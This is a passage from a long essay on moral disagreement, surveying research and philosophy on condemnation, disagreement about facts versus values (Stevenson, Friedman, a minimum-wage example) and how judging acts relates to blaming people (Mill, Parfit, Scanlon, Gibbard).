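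Vegetarians' views of meat-eaters may be more negative in other places. *Underlying Differences Between Chinese Omnivores and Vegetarians* reports that Chinese vegetarians were most negative about ordinary meat-eaters, less negative about meat-eaters who chose their meat conscientiously, and least negative about vegans. A negative attitude isn't necessarily a moral one, but this is roughly the order that meat-eaters would have feared.

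Some of the exaggeration may arise because people notice some vegetarians more than others. The subtitle of Bolderdijk and Cornelissen's *How do you know someone's vegan?* (2022), "They won't always tell you", contradicts the old joke that vegans always tell you they are vegan. If those who keep quiet are also more tolerant, meat-eaters will form their impression of the whole group from its most critical members.

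There seems to be no direct replication of the two vegetarian studies. They build on 2008 research in which Monin and two colleagues asked participants to pick a burglar from a set of suspects, with the evidence pointing to the only Black man. Participants who had accused him disliked a person who refused to take part in such a biased task, whereas people who had only watched preferred the one who refused. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this research, both of which failed.

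One of the failed replications is less damaging than it sounds. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)* reports that the new study had only 75 participants. Those who had accused the suspect again liked the rebel less than an obedient person, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .097). Monin objected that the replicators had moved the experiment online and reduced an eight-minute writing exercise to a short question. However, Replication Index considers the original results suspicious because so many were only just significant. The effect could be real, but its reported size is not reliable.

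Later research on stereotypes supports a similar conclusion, though it did not test the same effect. According to *Moralistic stereotyping of vegans* (De Groeve, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2022), people may admire vegans for their moral aims and commitment but still think them arrogant and overcommitted. The students' word lists had shown the same mixture.

### What people think their opponents will accept

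People also expect condemnation in party politics. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* notes that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimate how much the other side dislikes and even dehumanizes them. They also misjudge what the other side believes, which can turn a dispute over taxes into a judgement of character.

*People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "basic morality bias", the exaggerated belief that opponents accept things almost everyone considers wrong, such as embezzlement, animal abuse or watching child pornography. In one of the paper's eight studies, 700 Americans estimated on average that 23% of the opposing party approved of such acts. In a separate survey, the true figure was below 5% for both parties, according to Scientific American's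 *People Overestimate Political Opponents’ Immorality*.

The comparison makes the bias look larger than it is, because the same people estimated that 13% of their own party approved. People are bad at guessing small percentages. In an earlier survey, for example, Republicans thought that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the figure was about 6%. So only about half of the error about opponents comes from their being opponents, and a 50-cent bonus for accurate answers did not significantly reduce that part. Participants who showed more of the bias were more likely to describe opponents as less than fully human and were less willing to talk to them.

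The team found signs of the same thing in nearly six million posts by 5,806 politically partisan Twitter users. In 2013 the users wrote words such as "rapist", "thief" and "sociopath" about political targets a few dozen times, no more often than about other celebrities. From 2016 they did so more than 500 times a year. This is still a small share of all the posts, and counting words doesn't distinguish baseless insults from reports of convictions.

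Puryear and colleagues then tried to correct the bias by telling participants that one opponent condemned six of these wrongs. In one study, 810 people expected to solve puzzles with a partner and could ask for a different one.

| Partner | Dehumanization score | Participants who asked to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Political opponent | 3.75 | 16.7% |
| Political opponent who condemns the six wrongs | 2.60 | 9.8% |
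| Political ally | 2.66 | 5.8% |

When a political opponent condemned the wrongs, participants dehumanized that partner no more than they dehumanized an ally, even though they still knew the partner disagreed with them. Much of the hostility must therefore have come from what they assumed the disagreement showed about the other person, rather than from the disagreement itself.

The correction also had a larger effect than telling participants that an opponent enjoyed the same everyday activities, such as listening to music. In another study, reading that one opponent condemned all six wrongs lowered participants' estimate of the share of the opposing party that approved of those wrongs from about 15% to 9%. Reading that the opponent condemned only one wrong did not change the estimate, though it still made participants dehumanize the party less. In a pilot survey, 80% of people had predicted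 that such a correction would not change how they saw someone.

The correction had less effect on what people did. In one experiment, 57% of those who received it signed up for information from an organization that brings the two parties together, compared with 45% of those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test how long the effects last, and corrections of other political misperceptions have faded over time. Still, the results suggest that, as a precaution, the minister and her opponents could each say that they don't want children to be poisoned before they argue about petrol, even if this sounds too obvious to be worth saying, as it did to the people in the pilot survey.

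### Moral conviction

Some people hold moral beliefs in a way that makes condemnation more likely. Psychologists call a belief a moral conviction when a person connects it with their basic sense of right and wrong. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) write in their review of this research, *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, that people experience such beliefs as absolute, objective and universal.

Universalizability accounts for only one of those three features. The visitor who avoids sugar must think that her reason applies to her hostess, but she needn't think that it overrides every other reason or that she can't be mistaken. The minister gave a credence of only 0.5 to the theory that favours an immediate ban. If that theory is true, it is true for everyone, but she can still think her opponents are as likely as not to be right. Someone who hears her principle as condemnation may wrongly assume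 that she is certain of it.

Decety and colleagues say conviction also gives people the courage to resist injustice even when they suffer for it, and it is hard to imagine Heyrick or Garrison without it. But they also link it to dogmatism, intolerance and support for punishment, including vigilante violence. People with strong convictions are less willing to look for information that might correct them. American liberals and conservatives are both more likely to share articles on highly moralized subjects such as immigration, even when the articles are false.

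People also direct some of this condemnation at their own side. The review describes a "black sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders for the same offence. In economic games, for example, participants punish uncooperative members of their own group more severely than uncooperative strangers. This may partly explain why American abolitionists fought each other so bitterly, and why a reformer who accepts a half-measure can get more abuse from her allies than from people who want no reform.

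### When the charge is true

Some moral disagreement is condemnation. In a video about reasons to go vegan, the animal rights group PETA said that it takes a small person to beat a defenceless animal and "an even smaller person to eat one". A meat-eater could reasonably hear that as a remark about their character. *The cost of attributing moral blame* quotes it as an example of how campaigners who want to draw attention to harm also end up blaming their audience, perhaps without meaning to, and suggests that this may defeat their purpose.

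Political opponents also often blame each other sincerely. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* analyses party hostility as blame. Following an influential theory in moral psychology, it predicts that liberals will blame conservatives for lacking compassion towards vulnerable people, and that conservatives will blame liberals for lacking love and respect for their country. It predicts that the two sides will otherwise blame in much the same way, for instance by asking whether the other person acted intentionally.

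These judgements can spread beyond politics. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals* found that Americans felt less empathy for members of the other party even when their suffering had nothing to do with politics, both because they disliked these people and because they thought them immoral. In the first study the effect came mainly from liberals, although that study was too small to show reliably that the two sides differed. People who feel condemned for their political views may therefore be right. Other research suggests, however, that people more often consider their opponents foolish than evil.

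A listener can usually tell whether a speaker is judging only an act, or also the people who do it, by asking what the speaker would say if the person had acted in ignorance, had been under pressure, or were the speaker's own mother. A speaker who makes no allowances in those cases, or who uses words such as "cruel" and "greedy" that already describe a motive, is judging people as well as acts.

Even when the charge of condemnation is true, it doesn't show that the principle is false. A Jamaican planter who complained in 1830 that the abolitionists condemned him was probably right, but he would still have needed an argument for slavery. If he deserved the condemnation, his complaint was no objection, and if he didn't, the abolitionists could have withdrawn it and still demanded that he free his slaves.

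A reformer who avoids blaming people is probably easier to like, but may also seem less serious. Flexitarians, for example, eat some meat but try to limit it. In an interview for PsyPost's *moralistic impressions help explain the reduced social attractiveness of vegetarians and vegans*, Ben De Groeve, who studies attitudes to vegans, said that people see flexitarians as moral, less moralistic than vegans and better company, but also as lacking commitment.

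## Disagreement about means and disagreement about ends

Some of the minister's opponents share her aim but would rather tax leaded petrol than ban it, because they expect a tax to work sooner. Others know that lead harms children and still prefer cheap petrol. A good study of fuel taxes could narrow her disagreement with the first group but not with the second.

### What evidence can settle

In the 1940s the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and at least one of them wants to change that. They disagree in attitude when they want things they cannot both have. In one of Stevenson's examples, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees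 that it is dangerous and wants to play anyway, so a medical report would not help her persuade him.

Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve disagreement in both attitude and belief. When a union asks for higher wages and the company refuses, they disagree in attitude because they want different things. They may also disagree about facts, such as how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. In Stevenson's view, a fact is relevant only if it might change what somebody wants, and the argument ends when the two sides want the same thing, even if they still disagree about some of the facts.

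Evidence can settle a dispute only if the two sides would want the same thing once they agreed on the facts. Stevenson concluded that the growth of science "may leave many disputes about values permanently unsolved". Yale denied him tenure, apparently because he had accepted that some ethical disputes have no rational solution.

He also held that moral judgements express attitudes as well as describe facts. His distinction is useful even to people who reject that theory. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that either John or his mother must be mistaken about whether the fun is worth the risk, but would still have to agree that a medical report can't show which of them it is.

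### A minimum wage in numbers

In April 2024 California set a $20 hourly minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains. McKenzie (2025), in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?*, quotes an estimate by Clemens and colleagues that employment in the sector fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country between September 2023 and September 2024, a loss of about 18,000 jobs. McKenzie, an economist who opposes minimum wages, observes that supporters usually quote the percentage and opponents the number of jobs.

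To see where facts and values enter, suppose that all these workers had earned $16 an hour, that those who keep their jobs work the same hours as before, and that customers pay for the whole increase through higher prices. Suppose too that workers who lose their jobs find no others, and that the restaurants lose as much in sales as they save on those workers' wages. Let *e* be the share of workers who lose their jobs. That is a question of fact. Let *v* be how much a customer's dollar matters compared with a worker's, and let *w* be how much more it matters to lose a dollar by losing one's job than to gain one through a raise. Those are questions of value. For each original worker, an hour under the new law is then worth

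4(1 − *e*) − 4(1 − *e*)*v* − 16*ew*.

The terms represent the raise, the cost to customers and the lost wages. Three voters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, all set *w* at 2.

| | Share of jobs they expect to go (*e*) | Weight on a customer's dollar (*v*) | Value of the law | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.7% | 0.5 | +1.08 | For |
| Ben | 2.7% | 0.9 | −0.47 | Against |
| Cleo | 10% | 0.5 | −1.40 | Against |

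Ben and Cleo vote the same way, but Cleo has more in common with Ana. If Cleo accepted the 2.7% estimate, she would change sides. Ben already accepts it, but he opposes the law because many of the customers are poor too, and he doesn't see why their money should count for much less.

Evidence could still change Ben's mind, since he would support the law if it eliminated fewer than about 1.2% of jobs. Ana would oppose it if it eliminated more than about 5.9%. They disagree at any estimate between those figures, including the current 2.7%, so refining that estimate to 2.71% would not bring them closer to agreement.

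They may also have left out facts that matter to both of them. McKenzie argues that employers respond to a minimum wage by cutting benefits and demanding harder work, which leaves workers worse off overall because they valued what they lost more than the extra pay. If that is true, Ana should oppose the law by her own standards. But McKenzie also says these workers had only limited benefits to lose, so employers may not be able to take back most of a $4 raise this way.

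A fourth voter might object that the state has no right to stop a willing worker from accepting $17. If she is firm about this, none of these estimates matters to her. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar objection in 1966, alongside his argument that minimum wages destroy jobs.

### Friedman's prediction and the economists' answers

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Friedman ventured that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about economic policy mostly because they predict different consequences. Economists could in principle eliminate such differences, whereas over basic values "men can ultimately only fight". His main example was the minimum wage. Everyone wanted workers to have a living wage, he thought, but supporters of a legal minimum predicted that it would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would put people out of work and so increase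 poverty.

He added that his claim was itself factual, so evidence could refute it. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested it on people who knew the evidence well. In the summer of 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists in labour economics and public finance at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists (39% of those asked) and 69 public finance specialists (66%).

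The economists marked their support for various policies on a line from 0 to 100. They also estimated the relevant quantities, such as how many teenage jobs a 10% rise in the minimum wage would destroy. They answered four questions about values: how much the government should redistribute income, how much it should do so if redistribution did no economic damage, and how it should weigh equity against efficiency and social against individual responsibility. Fuchs and colleagues combined these four answers into one score and calculated how much of the variation in support for each policy the score alone explained, and how much the factual estimates alone explained.

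| Policy | Explained by values | Explained by estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 2.5% |
| Raise the petrol tax | 21% | 0.5% |
| Make it easier to form a union | 36% | 11% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 28% | 20% |
| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | 11% | 24% |

The evidence went against Friedman most clearly on his own example, the minimum wage. The labour economists were split over raising it from $4.25 to $5.15, with an average score of 53 and answers spread about as widely as if they had marked the line at random. Their estimates of job losses also differed, with the middle half expecting a 10% rise to destroy between none and 3% of teenage jobs. But these estimates hardly predicted who supported the increase, and the values score explained support just as well without them.

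School funding showed the opposite pattern, since economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, whatever their values. Across all the policies, the typical correlation between values and policy views was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public finance specialists. The typical correlation between estimates and policy views was only 0.18 and 0.13, respectively.

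The survey may understate the importance of facts. Its only question about the effects of the minimum wage concerned teenagers' jobs, so it would have missed an economist who supported the increase because she expected it to help adults. Economists also read some questions differently, and the resulting noise in their estimates weakens any correlation. And the values questions may have measured factual beliefs. Someone who thinks redistribution does great damage to the economy may say she cares more about efficiency than equity when her real objection is to that damage. Fuchs and colleagues doubted this but could not devise a good test. They also cite Robert Whaples's 1996 finding that labour economists who expected larger job losses were less likely to support an increase, though he had not taken their values into account.

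Friedman's claim was about disinterested people, and these economists were about as disinterested as anyone he was likely to find, since no professor's salary depends on the minimum wage. His prediction that research would reduce the disagreement has also done badly. There are now hundreds of studies, and each side has its own collection to cite. McKenzie, who thinks Friedman was right about minimum wages, calls him "dead wrong" about how far research would reduce the disagreement.

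Research can produce agreement about facts, as it did on how much unions raise wages. The economist H. Gregg Lewis had spent years reconciling the studies, and in 1996 the middle half of the labour economists' estimates fell between 10% and 15%. The economists were still divided over whether to make unions easier to form.

### How reasonable people come to differ

Ana and Ben need not think each other selfish or dishonest. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls listed what he called the burdens of judgment, the reasons why people who think carefully and argue in good faith still disagree. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them, and Friedman himself called "living wage" an ambiguous phrase. People's experiences also affect how they read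 evidence and weigh values. A woman who once spent a year out of work may worry more about lost jobs than one who has spent ten years in badly paid ones. There are often different kinds of moral considerations on both sides. And no society has room for every value, so people must choose among values they would like to keep.

Rawls concluded that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, and that reasonable people will not use state power to impose their whole outlook on others. He did not conclude that all views are equally good. The burdens of judgment also don't make every disagreement reasonable. A restaurant owner who opposes the $20 wage only because it would cost him money is acting from self-interest, not because the concepts involved are vague.

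Several of the burdens concern values, so people can disagree in good faith about ends as well as means. An opponent can be reasonable without sharing one's aims.

### Where the distinction breaks down

People can agree on an end and on what would achieve it, yet disagree about whether anyone may use those means. Two police chiefs may both want to prevent a bombing and both expect a suspect to talk under torture, but only one is willing to torture him. Better evidence about interrogation would not settle their disagreement, because it is what Stevenson calls a disagreement in attitude. A disagreement about means is therefore not always a disagreement in belief, and a politician who tells opponents of torture that they differ only over methods has missed their objection.

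An apparent end can also turn out to be a means. Someone may want more equal incomes for their own sake, or because she expects equality to reduce crime. If her reason is crime, crime figures should matter to her, although her opponents may have thought they were arguing with her about basic values.

Stevenson recognised that attitudes affect factual beliefs, as when people who want one more beer convince themselves that the pub is still open. Friedman warned that experts as well as laymen are tempted to fit their factual conclusions to their values. In the survey of economists, correlations between labour economists' values and their estimates were mostly small, but 30% were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Their values may have influenced their estimates, or the other way round.

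The economists were also too sure of themselves. Fuchs and colleagues asked each economist for a range they were 95% confident contained the true figure. For teenage job losses, about a quarter of the ranges did not even contain the group's median estimate. So Cleo's 10% could be an honest mistake, a careless guess or a convenient excuse. How much she is to blame depends partly on what she could have checked.

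### When the two sides don't trust the same evidence

Stevenson assumed that science can normally settle disagreements in belief, but this requires both sides to accept the same evidence. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, describe disputes in which the two sides do not. Their examples include abortion, climate policy, and lockdowns and compulsory vaccination in a pandemic.

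In one illustration, the imaginary country of Scismoria is divided over a traditional practice called Treginda. Its critics consider it so harmful that even debating whether it should continue offends them. Its defenders call the critics "scismoriphobic". No policy can satisfy both groups, because doing nothing also means allowing Treginda. The quarrel would probably outlast a vote or a law, and discussion drives people further apart. Each side wants to silence the other, and protests spread into everyday life.

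Lyreskog and colleagues add "contested epistemologies" to these features, meaning that the two sides disagree about which sources and methods to trust. If a study found that Treginda harmed children, Treginda's defenders might reply that outsiders had paid for the study or that surveys cannot measure such harm. In the minister's country, some drivers might believe that the scientists who tested children's blood for lead were working for the railways. More blood tests would not persuade these drivers and might look to them like part of the same plot.

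Most of these features are matters of degree, and they depend on circumstances as well as on the subject. Lyreskog and colleagues never say what Treginda is, and they point out that it could be as trivial as which end of an egg to break, the question two nations go to war over in *Gulliver's Travels*. Abortion may divide one country bitterly and not another. It is therefore risky to judge from the subject alone whether more evidence will help, and a dispute can cool down as circumstances change. Such disputes are not always bad for a society, since Lyreskog and colleagues think they can lead to moral progress.

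When two sides distrust each other's evidence, they may do better to agree on who should collect it before anyone knows what it will show. The minister could invite the drivers' association to choose the laboratory. This won't persuade everyone, but a driver who refuses even that gives her some reason to think his objection isn't to the science.

### More stupid than evil

People who believe an opponent shares their aims still have to explain why he wants the wrong policy, and the easiest explanation is that he is a fool. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, tested this in four studies with a total of 1,660 Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores were worse, participants rated both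 political sides on six descriptions of stupidity, such as "illogical", and six of immorality, such as "have bad intentions".

| | Opponents' stupidity | Opponents' immorality | Gap | Same gap for own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: liberals and conservatives | 4.44 | 3.67 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Study 2: voting in North Carolina | 4.18 | 3.19 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Study 3: representative sample | 4.35 | 3.98 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
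| Study 4: Democrats and Republicans | 4.87 | 4.18 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Krauthammer was right about conservatives but wrong about liberals, since both sides considered their opponents more stupid than evil. In the second study, participants learned how each side had voted on six amendments to the state constitution, including one requiring voters to show photo identification. They also attributed their opponents' votes more to stupidity than to bad character.

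Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because "not thinking clearly" is a milder insult than "bad moral character". Participants also tended to rate their own side as more stupid than immoral. But the gap was always larger for opponents, and subtracting the gap for their own side still leaves about a quarter to half a point. Opponents' average immorality rating was also around the middle of the scale, so participants did not consider them morally faultless.

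A Pew poll found the opposite, with 55% of Republicans considering Democrats more immoral than the average American and only 36% considering them less intelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47% and 38%. Hartman and colleagues suggest that the comparison with an average American may explain the different result, since about half of Americans are on the other side. People make both accusations, and which one they make more often seems to depend on how researchers ask.

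Hartman and colleagues explain the charge of stupidity partly by naive realism, people's tendency to think that they see the world as it is. People who think this will assume that anyone who disagrees with them has missed something. Friedman's view of policy disputes can encourage the same assumption, because if everyone wants the same thing and the evidence has been gathered, those who still disagree must be slow to understand it.

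### Why "we only disagree about means" can insult

Reformers often tell their opponents that both sides want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it. They usually mean this kindly, and it does withdraw the accusation of bad motives. But an opponent may take it to mean that he is ignorant, which some people mind more than being called immoral.

An opponent of a policy may feel that the reformer hasn't listened if he answers her moral objection with facts. Suppose she opposes a minimum wage because it restricts people's freedom to make their own bargains. If the reformer tells her that new employment figures should reassure her, he treats her moral objection as a factual mistake. She could fairly reply that if he took her objection seriously, he would argue against it.

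People can also find a belief morally offensive. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* argues that people often blame their opponents for holding a belief, even when those opponents haven't acted on it. One of its examples is "How could you believe that poor people are just lazy?!" The question is about a factual belief, but the speaker assumes that only a callous person could hold it. If Ben tells Ana that higher pay would only make fast-food workers lazier, he is predicting a policy's effects, but a fast-food worker who overhears him will still be insulted.

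The minister can avoid some of this by asking her opponents what evidence would change their minds. Fuchs and colleagues suggested that future surveys ask economists the same question. If an opponent says he would support the ban provided it added less than a penny a litre to the price of petrol, she knows which study to commission. If he says nothing would change his mind, she should stop sending him studies and ask what he values. She should also tell him what would change her mind, such as proof that a tax would clear the air a year sooner, because otherwise he may reasonably suspect that she expects only him to learn from the exchange.

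## Judging an act and judging the person who does it

Even if the minister questions her opponents carefully, a colleague may still vote for a policy that harms children. She can judge that his vote was wrong, but she also has to decide what to think of him. John Stuart Mill discussed both judgements in *Utilitarianism* (1861), and he seems to connect them differently in different chapters.

### Mill on acts and agents

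Critics complained that utilitarians judge acts coldly by their results and ignore the qualities of the people who do them. Mill replied in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* that no ethical standard makes an act good or bad because a good or bad man did it. He argued that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes for a reward, and that betraying a friend's trust is wrong even if the aim is to help another friend to whom one owes more. Mill thought the motive mattered a great deal to the worth of the man but not to the morality of the act.

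A clergyman objected that a tyrant might pull his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his intention, not just his motive, and is therefore doing something else, since the rescue is only the first step of the torture. Mill thought that blameworthy acts often come from admirable qualities, but he considered good actions the best proof of a good character in the long run.

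In chapter 5, Mill wrote that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by public opinion or, failing that, by "the reproaches of his own conscience". He thought this distinguished immoral acts from merely inexpedient ones. If he was right, the hostess who served slave-grown sugar had some reason to feel accused, because her visitor's principle implied that she ought at least to have a bad conscience.

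Mill's two chapters are easier to reconcile on character than they first appear. The man who betrays one friend to help another may deserve a bad conscience for it and still be a better man than most. Mill never says that a wrong act makes someone a bad person. But in chapter 5 he seems to say that anyone who thinks an act wrong must also think that the person who did it deserves some reproach.

Chapters 2 and 5 are harder to reconcile on what makes an act wrong. Suppose a legislator votes for a bill that would do 90 units of good instead of one that would do 100. On the usual reading of chapter 2, she acts wrongly because she could have done more good. On one reading of chapter 5, she acts wrongly only if it would be best to punish or blame her. If blaming her would do 3 units of good by making her more careful, but 5 units of harm by making other legislators timid, then her vote was not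 wrong on that reading.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Brink argues that the view in chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, which he calls sanction utilitarianism, is inconsistent. On this view, an act is wrong only if it is best to blame the person who does it. Blaming is itself an act, so it would be wrong only if it were best to blame the blamer, and so on without end. Mill avoids this regress by judging blame directly by its results, but then he applies one standard to blaming and another to everything else.

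A utilitarian can avoid the problem by keeping the position in chapter 2 and treating blame as a separate act with its own results. On this view, the legislator's vote was wrong, and it would also be wrong to blame her for it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek take this approach to Harriet Tubman.

*Utilitarianism* itself may not support this solution. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* treats the remark about punishment as an observation about how Mill's readers used the word "wrong", which Mill could have made without agreeing with them. But he probably did agree, since he went on to write that the notions of right and wrong rest on the distinction between what people deserve punishment for and what they don't. *Mill's act-utilitarian interpreters on Utilitarianism chapter V paragraph 14* (Miller 2020) criticizes three attempts, including one by Brink,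 to fit the passage into the simpler theory.

### Words for acts and words for people

Frankena distinguishes judgements of moral obligation, that an act or kind of act is right, wrong or a duty, from judgements of moral value, that a person, motive or character trait is good, vicious, saintly or despicable. Some words obscure this difference. A "good deed" can mean one with a good motive or one with good results, so two people who agree about everything that happened can still disagree about whether a selfish donation was a good deed.

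Frankena lists "blameworthy" among the words for people, but unlike "saintly", it connects a person with an act, because a person is always blameworthy for something. Most of the philosophical disagreement is about that connection.

Frankena did not think either kind of judgement could replace the other. He wrote in the 1973 edition of *Ethics* that "traits without principles are blind" and "principles without traits are impotent", in a passage that Hauptli (2013) summarizes in *Supplement on William Frankena's "A Critique of Virtue-Based Ethics"*. An official has to know what honesty requires of her, and that knowledge is useless if she has no inclination to act on it.

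### Six doctors

A doctor gives a patient a drug that all the evidence suggests is safe, and it kills him. Some people will say the doctor did something wrong through no fault of her own, and others that she did nothing wrong. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that both can be right because they are using "wrong" in different senses. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions, each of which relies on an ordinary sense of "wrong" that he leaves undefined.

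- An act is wrong in the **fact-relative** sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the person knew all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the **evidence-relative** sense if it would be wrong if the person believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.
- It is wrong in the **belief-relative** sense if it would be wrong if the person's actual beliefs about the facts were true.

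Parfit applied these definitions to six cases, which the blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) describes. The doctor who trusted good evidence appears in case 5.

| Case | What the doctor expects | What the evidence supports | What happens | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cure | Death | Death | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | Death | Cure | Cure | Right | Right | Wrong |
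| 3 | Cure | Death | Cure | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Death | Cure | Death | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Cure | Cure | Death | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6 | Death | Death | Cure | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

According to Parfit, whether a doctor deserves blame depends mainly on the last column. The doctors in cases 2, 4 and 6 deserve blame because they were trying to kill their patients, even though two of the patients recovered. The doctor in case 5 doesn't deserve blame, even though her patient died.

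Case 1 is harder to judge because the doctor was trying to cure his patient but believed something that the evidence contradicted. If he didn't read the warning on the packet, he deserves blame for that despite his good intentions. The table doesn't show whether he was careless or made a mistake that any competent doctor might make.

Cases 2 and 4 raise the question of luck. Both doctors tried to kill their patients, but only one succeeded. Parfit accepted what he called the Kantian view, on which they are equally blameworthy because they differ only in luck. Harman (2019) disagrees in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*. She thinks a driver who has had one glass of wine too many and kills a child is more blameworthy than one who drove in the same state and met nobody. The child's family can resent the first driver for the death, but the second driver caused no death for anyone to resent. If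 Parfit is right, two ministers who ignore the same safety warning are equally to blame, even if it leads to disaster for only one of them.

People can also knowingly do what is wrong in the fact-relative sense and deserve no blame. Harman adapts an example from Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three drugs. Drug A will cure the patient but has an unpleasant side effect. One of the other two will cure him without the side effect and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell them apart. He gives drug A, knowing that it isn't the best of the three, and anyone would blame him if he gambled instead. Similarly, the minister might know that one of two substitutes for lead is harmless and the other far more poisonous. If she can't find out which, she should settle for cutting the amount of lead, although she knows that a better policy exists.

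The Philosophers' Magazine considers whether one sense of "wrong" would be enough if people said what they were taking as given. They could say that an act was wrong given the facts but not given what the person believed. The magazine objects that whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely, so there is no answer to what she ought to do given only that she promised. This is a good objection to considering one fact in isolation. It is less damaging to "given what the doctor believed", because a doctor's beliefs normally give her a fairly full picture of her situation. In a political argument, it is probably clear enough to say that a vote was wrong given what everyone knows now but reasonable given what the legislator knew then.

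### Wrongdoing from good motives

The doctor in case 5 is blameless because she didn't know what the drug would do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a kind of blameless wrongdoing that doesn't depend on ignorance. Clare can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She loves her child, so she helps the child. If the right act is the one with the best results, Clare has acted wrongly and knows it. But she acted from love, and she should not try to lose that love, because parents who love their children do more good over their lives than parents who are always impartial. Parfit concluded that Clare acted wrongly but was not to blame.

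A legislator who always keeps her promises may vote as she promised a colleague, even when breaking her word would do more good. A utilitarian could call her vote wrong and still want parliament to be full of people like her.

Someone who isn't a consequentialist may see no wrongdoing to excuse, since most people think a parent may put her own child first. The example shows only that some moral theories separate wrongness from blame. There are also limits to what a good motive can excuse, and Parfit's argument doesn't set them precisely. Nobody would excuse Clare for letting a thousand strangers die to spare her child a cold.

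### Scanlon on permissibility and blame

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) separates wrongness from blame without relying on consequentialism. He thinks whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the reasons that moved the person who did it. The reasons that moved the person determine what Scanlon calls the act's meaning, which is its significance for that person and others.

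Suppose a legislator votes to ban leaded petrol only because he wants to ruin a rival who owns the refinery. His vote is permissible, because the ban protects children whatever his motive. But his rival, and anyone else who depends on him, can learn from the vote how he treats people he dislikes. Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility, for instance when they make further harm more likely.

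On Scanlon's account, people are blameworthy if what they did shows an attitude towards others that damages the relationships others can have with them. To blame them is to judge that this is so and change one's own attitudes accordingly, perhaps by trusting them less or no longer wanting to be their friend. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon offers this as an alternative to seeing blame as a moral sanction, as Mill does in chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, or as a kind of evaluation.

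This account explains why voters can dismiss a minister without blaming her. If she is honest but incompetent, they stop relying on her judgement but have no reason to doubt her goodwill. The account works less well for blaming the dead. People blame a Jamaican planter of 1830, though nobody alive has a relationship with him that they could change.

Scanlon's view of permissibility is also controversial. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Allan Gibbard uses terror bombing to introduce the problem. Terror bombing is impermissible even if it would reduce the total number of deaths, but attacks on military targets that kill just as many civilians may sometimes be permissible. Scanlon thinks the obvious explanation, that the terror bomber aims to kill civilians, is an illusion. Gibbard calls the half of Scanlon's book about blame "revolutionary", though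 his own theory ties blame to wrongness much more closely.

### Wrongness as what deserves blame

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposed that when people call an act wrong, they mean roughly that someone in a normal state of mind would be to blame if he did it because he wasn't motivated enough to avoid it. He is to blame if it makes sense for him to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. Stephen Darwall defended a similar view in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He thinks moral duties are demands that people have the authority to make of each other, and that an act is wrong if a person would deserve blame for doing it without an excuse.

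Both philosophers can point out that denying the connection sounds odd. Suppose someone says that a minister did something morally wrong, knew it was wrong and had no excuse, but that nobody has any reason to criticize her for it and she has no reason to feel guilty. It is hard to see how her act was wrong rather than just unwise. Mill tried to draw the same distinction in chapter 5.

The main objection is that these theories explain things backwards. If someone asks why a poisoner deserves blame, the natural answer is that poisoning people is wrong. This answer seems circular if wrong acts are defined as those that deserve blame. Gibbard tries to avoid the circle by treating guilt and anger as emotions that people can have without already having the idea of wrongness. Some utilitarians also object that Clare acted wrongly and needs no excuse. Gibbard or Darwall could reply that she did less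 good than she could have, and that calling this "wrong" adds nothing.

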